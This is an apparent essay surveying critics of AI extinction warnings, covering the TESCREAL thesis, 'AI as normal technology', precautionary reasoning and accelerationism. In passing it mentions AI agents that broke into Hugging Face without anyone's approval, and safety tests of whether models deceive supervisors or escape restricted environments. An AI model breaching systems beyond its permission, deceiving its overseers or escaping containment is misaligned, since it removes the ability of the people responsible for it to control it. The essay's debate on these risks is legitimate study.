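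The evidence mostly suggests that warnings of extinction don't distract from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about extinction made readers take those harms less seriously. Bernie Sanders, the most prominent politician to take up the warnings, hasn't dropped older subjects such as jobs either. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* complains about his demands for a robot tax and a halt to new data centres, and about a report from his Senate committee that AI could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Bender and Hanna (2026) still devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to what they called his "descent into doomerism".

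The complaint makes sense from the critics' point of view. If extinction by AI is a fantasy, any time a senator spends on it is wasted, even if he also spends time on jobs. Their case therefore rests mainly on their low opinion of the technology. They say that language models produce fluent text without understanding any of it. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the term AI was a marketing device from its first use in the 1950s, and that sellers use it to lump unrelated technologies together. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can then make a chatbot seem more credible.

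In *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, Singal thinks Bender and Hanna have let moral outrage affect their judgment of how useful AI is. He argues that the important question for AI's effect on the economy is whether it can do an assistant's work competently, regardless of what happens inside it. The journalist Osita Nwanevu replied that what happens inside AI does matter, because we are also asking whether it can be a tool for doctors or can be a doctor.

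Nwanevu is right that a system's inner workings could limit what it does. But someone who predicts such a limit should be able to say which tasks it rules out, and sceptics' predictions of that kind have often been wrong in recent years, including those about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* cites left-wing writers who still treat the question as settled, among them the novelist Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". It criticises them for leaving the debate about a threat to workers' livelihoods to the right.

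The journalist Garrison Lovely says in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* that the quarrel between the two camps hides a deeper one, between people who want to make AI more profitable and people who want to make it more human.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the fear of superintelligence to a family of movements they call TESCREAL. Bareis and colleagues expand the acronym as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, supporters of the first four hope that technology will free people from their biological limits. Rationalists and effective altruists did most to develop the worry about AI, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap heavily, share a dream of utopia,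 and have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. If they are right, policymakers have reason to ask whose interests the warnings about superintelligence leave out.

Many of the factual claims in this argument are accurate. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches media coverage of technology, credits three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, with the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Weiss-Blatt reasonably asks journalists to tell their audiences who is issuing the warnings and who funds them.

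An idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true. Some physicists distrusted the Big Bang partly because one of its first proponents was a Catholic priest, but the theory was right. The origin does affect how much weight to give the number of people who agree. If ten signatories all learned the argument from the same book and forum, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of ten people who reached it separately.

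It is also hard to explain everyone's worry by a utopian creed. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) gives a simpler explanation for Hinton and Bengio, though also an unflattering one. They spent years battling critics who doubted that a computer could mimic the human mind, and having won, they now seem deeply invested in the idea that their creations have no limits.

The biggest problem with the label TESCREAL is that it covers people on opposite sides of the debate about AI risk. Bareis and colleagues credit the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, and their ties to Vice President JD Vance, with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Vance told the Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, and Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of the idea that AI poses an existential risk. The label covers both Andreessen, who wants to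 speed up AI development, and Yudkowsky, who wants to stop it, so it can't explain why they disagree.

Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls spending months among Bostrom's circle a decade ago. He found them fascinating but didn't believe their argument, and concluded that their kind of rationalism, taken to extremes, could amount to madness. He also admits that the people and their ideas are no longer remotely fringe.

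### Old fears and new machines

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) compares warnings of AI doom with religious prophecies about the end of the world. Thelot writes that most such prophecies follow six stages: the world is corrupt, a prophet warns of a catastrophe, a period of trials begins, humanity comes close to destruction, a saviour intervenes, and paradise follows. In the AI version, the corruption is the flawed human body, the trials are mass unemployment, and the saviour is the researcher who works out how to align a superintelligence. Thelot infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

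Warnings of AI doom fit Thelot's pattern less closely than they seem to. The AI prophecy on Thelot's list is a promise of escape from our mortal bodies, which is a hope of AI's enthusiasts. Yudkowsky and Soares don't promise paradise if AI development continues on its current path. A danger can also match the pattern and still be real. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists finding a way to divert an asteroid at the last second, and asteroids do hit the Earth.

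History also fits poorly with the idea of an ancient anxiety. Palladium finds almost no popular fear of technological apocalypse before the twentieth century. Intellectuals of the coal age knew that coal might run out and that industrial civilisation might end as a result, but the public took hardly any notice. If people carried a permanent dread that any new machine could trigger, we would expect to find more of it in the age of steam.

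Weiss-Blatt blames more recent causes, mainly the rationalist and effective altruist movements but also the economics of news. She quotes a Guardian writer who said in 2023 that the newspaper's piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its piece on the best cases. Editors do have an incentive to print frightening stories, but extinction remained a small part of the coverage, and the Dutch researchers who looked for a moral panic over ChatGPT in the press didn't find one.

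Critics on the right usually compare warnings of AI doom to warnings about climate change. The Dossier, a newsletter, calls AI doom a copy of the climate template, "reproduced almost line for line", in which the deadlines pass but the demands for government control continue. This comparison persuades only readers who already think the climate warnings were false. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, whom the newsletter mocks, drew the opposite lesson from climate change. He signed the extinction statement because people had ignored early climate warnings, and he thought it would be smart "to actually think this one through".

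Phillips accepts that there have been many false alarms, including one about microscopic black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. But he points out that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf does come. Earlier false alarms don't show that a later warning is false.

### Speculation and precaution

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had a related complaint about "speculative ethics", which he first made about nanotechnology. A writer starts with the harmless claim that if people could build a certain machine, it would raise a certain problem. A few pages later, the writer has dropped the "if" and treats the problem as urgent. Nordmann calls this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", a phrase that Bareis and colleagues quote.

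The argument about losing control of AI has at least three such conditions. People must build a superintelligence, give it the wrong goals and then be unable to correct it. Suppose someone gives the first a 50% chance, the second a 50% chance if the first comes true, and the third a 50% chance if both do:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

That makes 12.5%, close to the figures that alarmed people in September 2026. With a 10% chance at each step, the answer would be 0.1%. The result depends entirely on inputs that nobody can measure, which is the best reason to treat any stated P(doom) as a summary of someone's judgement.

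Bareis and colleagues say that futures like these cannot be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. They advise focusing less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on the features of present AI that such an outcome would require. This is good advice, and many safety researchers already follow it when they test whether a model deceives its supervisors or breaks out of its restricted environment.

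Some of the conditions have become less speculative. Jones wrote in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an October 2026 essay for a British campaign against AI companies, that there was no evidence of AI improving itself. That was too strong, since AI was already speeding up coding and, by Amodei's account, helping to build its successors. People still direct that work, so it isn't the runaway process that Good imagined, but critics can no longer dismiss self-improvement as pure invention.

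McKibben's reason for signing is that people who wait for proof of an irreversible harm may get it too late to act. This reasoning doesn't require a forecast, but it is weak when there is good evidence that the harm won't happen, as in the black hole scare. Physicists could reassure the public about the collider because cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Nobody can offer the same kind of evidence about a superintelligence, because none has ever existed.

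Precaution can also justify almost anything once the stakes include everyone alive. Weiss-Blatt lists talk of air strikes on data centres, along with proposals to monitor computers, shut down open models and hold developers criminally liable. A precaution should be judged by how much society would lose from it if the fear turned out to be wrong. Society would lose fairly little from outside testing and incident reports, but it could lose a great deal from a permanent ban on superintelligence, so supporters of a ban need more than ignorance of the odds to defend it.

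### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, argue that most people on either side of the AI debate misjudge how technology changes society. The title of their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, is misleading, because they count electricity and the internet as "normal" and expect AI to have very large effects too. They think utopians and pessimists both wrongly treat AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

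Some critics of the language of doom compare AI to electricity. Factory owners could buy electric motors decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. If AI spreads in a similar way, these critics argue, people will have time to notice problems and fix them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and want to study the prospect of AI that improves itself, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They reject what they call technological determinism, the belief that a superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and note that many heads of AI companies hold it. They favour a broad set of defences against AI risks, with aligning the models as only one of them. They think the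 most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover.

*The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) summarises an example from medicine used by Kapoor and his co-authors. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. A sceptic would call the trials proof that AI is overrated, while a determinist would assume that AI will somehow get round them. Kapoor and his co-authors would ask whether people can redesign the trials.

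So far, the evidence on jobs fits this view better than either extreme. AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, but mass unemployment hasn't followed. Of the critics' arguments, this one has held up best as AI has improved, because it doesn't assume that AI is weak.

The weakness of the bottleneck argument is that bottlenecks only slow down people who follow rules. Hospitals have to wait for trials and banks for their lawyers, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not wait for anyone's approval. AI could therefore cause a disaster quickly, at least on computer networks, even if the economy adopts it slowly. This is a good reason to value the resilience that Kapoor and his colleagues recommend, and not to count on having plenty of time. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that people like the 2025 essay mainly because they want it to be true.

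Freddie deBoer also says that AI is ordinary, but more bluntly. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he attacks the blogger Scott Alexander for insisting that it is "not ordinary technology", and sees little behind the excitement except hype about programs that return statistically likely text. Kapoor and his co-authors would disagree with deBoer almost as much as with Alexander.

### The case for speed

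Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, see the warnings as a threat to its benefits. Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder. In an earlier essay that year, he said AI can't want to kill anyone because it is mathematics and code and isn't alive. Seymour, a socialist, made a very similar argument three years later.

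Delaying advanced AI would indeed lead to some preventable deaths, and their number can be roughly estimated. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million deaths that it could have prevented. Some 8.2 billion people are alive, so the delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by 6 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.07 percentage points. Anyone who puts the risk at several per cent and thinks a year of safety work would make a real difference should therefore favour the delay, while someone who puts the risk at one in a million should side with Andreessen.

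Both the benefit and the loss from a pause are uncertain. A pause might not reduce the danger if rivals used it to catch up, as Trump warns China would. The loss may be lower than 6 million, because new medicines would have to wait for trials anyway. In practice, the argument about speed depends on the probability of catastrophe, which accelerationists have no better way of measuring than pessimists do.

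Conservative outlets mostly object to the regulation. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria. Everyone else loses* treats Coxon's interviews as a pitch for government control and slower innovation.

A few people on this side accept that AI might replace humanity and don't mind. Larry Page, who co-founded Google, has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, has said that AI could displace people and that "we should not resist succession". Very few people are likely to agree with them, but the disagreement is about values, so evidence about the size of the risk can't settle it.

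### Critics against one another

The critics agree in disliking talk of doom, but they have incompatible ideas about AI.

| Critic | How powerful AI is or will be | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Seymour | Much weaker than its makers say | Attend to who designs it, who profits and who pays |
| Newport | Today's companies can't build a superintelligence | Intervene against them |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Transformative, but slow to change society | Reform institutions and build resilience |
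| Andreessen | Immensely beneficial, and no threat to human survival | Don't slow it down |
| Page and Sutton | Able to succeed humanity | Let it |

Seymour and Andreessen can't both be right about what AI can do. If AI is as weak as Seymour's autocomplete theory implies, few of the lives Andreessen hopes to save depend on it. A politician therefore can't consistently quote one critic to show that AI is hype and another to show that America must not slow it down. Because the critics contradict each other, their arguments can't simply be combined into one case, and the critics can't simply be counted together as its supporters.

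Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale, yet he wants Congress to act against OpenAI and Anthropic because their pursuit of it makes them reckless. In practice he is closer to Sanders than to Andreessen. His position also shows that people can disagree about extinction and still agree that somebody should restrain the companies.

### People who share the worry but not the tone

Jones thinks AI could help build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, but he objects to the way people talk about the danger. He argues that company insiders announce a 10% or 20% chance of extinction, journalists repeat the round number without asking how anyone arrived at it, and the public learns to discount every warning, including the sound ones. He also points out that many of the same companies keep their training data secret, which makes the danger harder for anyone else to assess.

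The writer JA Westenberg, in *A Soft-Landing Manual for the Second Gilded Age*, calls doomerism "a form of political paralysis", because people who think the future is settled don't organise or vote. Lovely also wants a way between utopia and apocalypse, and Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) presents his view that managing the risks means taking on the concentrated power of the AI industry. Phillips would do this through trade unions and state regulation.

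The evidence partly supports these complaints. Extinction came last overall in both the American and the British tests of campaign messages, and most American voters who think AI will probably kill everyone leave it off their list of important issues. That looks a lot like paralysis, though it could mean they don't quite believe it. But politicians and executives made a burst of proposals just after the blunt warnings of September 2026. The Hugging Face breach probably did more to prompt those proposals than anyone's choice of words, so the episode doesn't settle which tone works better.

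Two days after Coxon resigned, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not answered the most essential question, which was what people should do about the threat. The Daily Wire instead objected to the answer he had given, which was to ask governments to regulate AI and slow it down.
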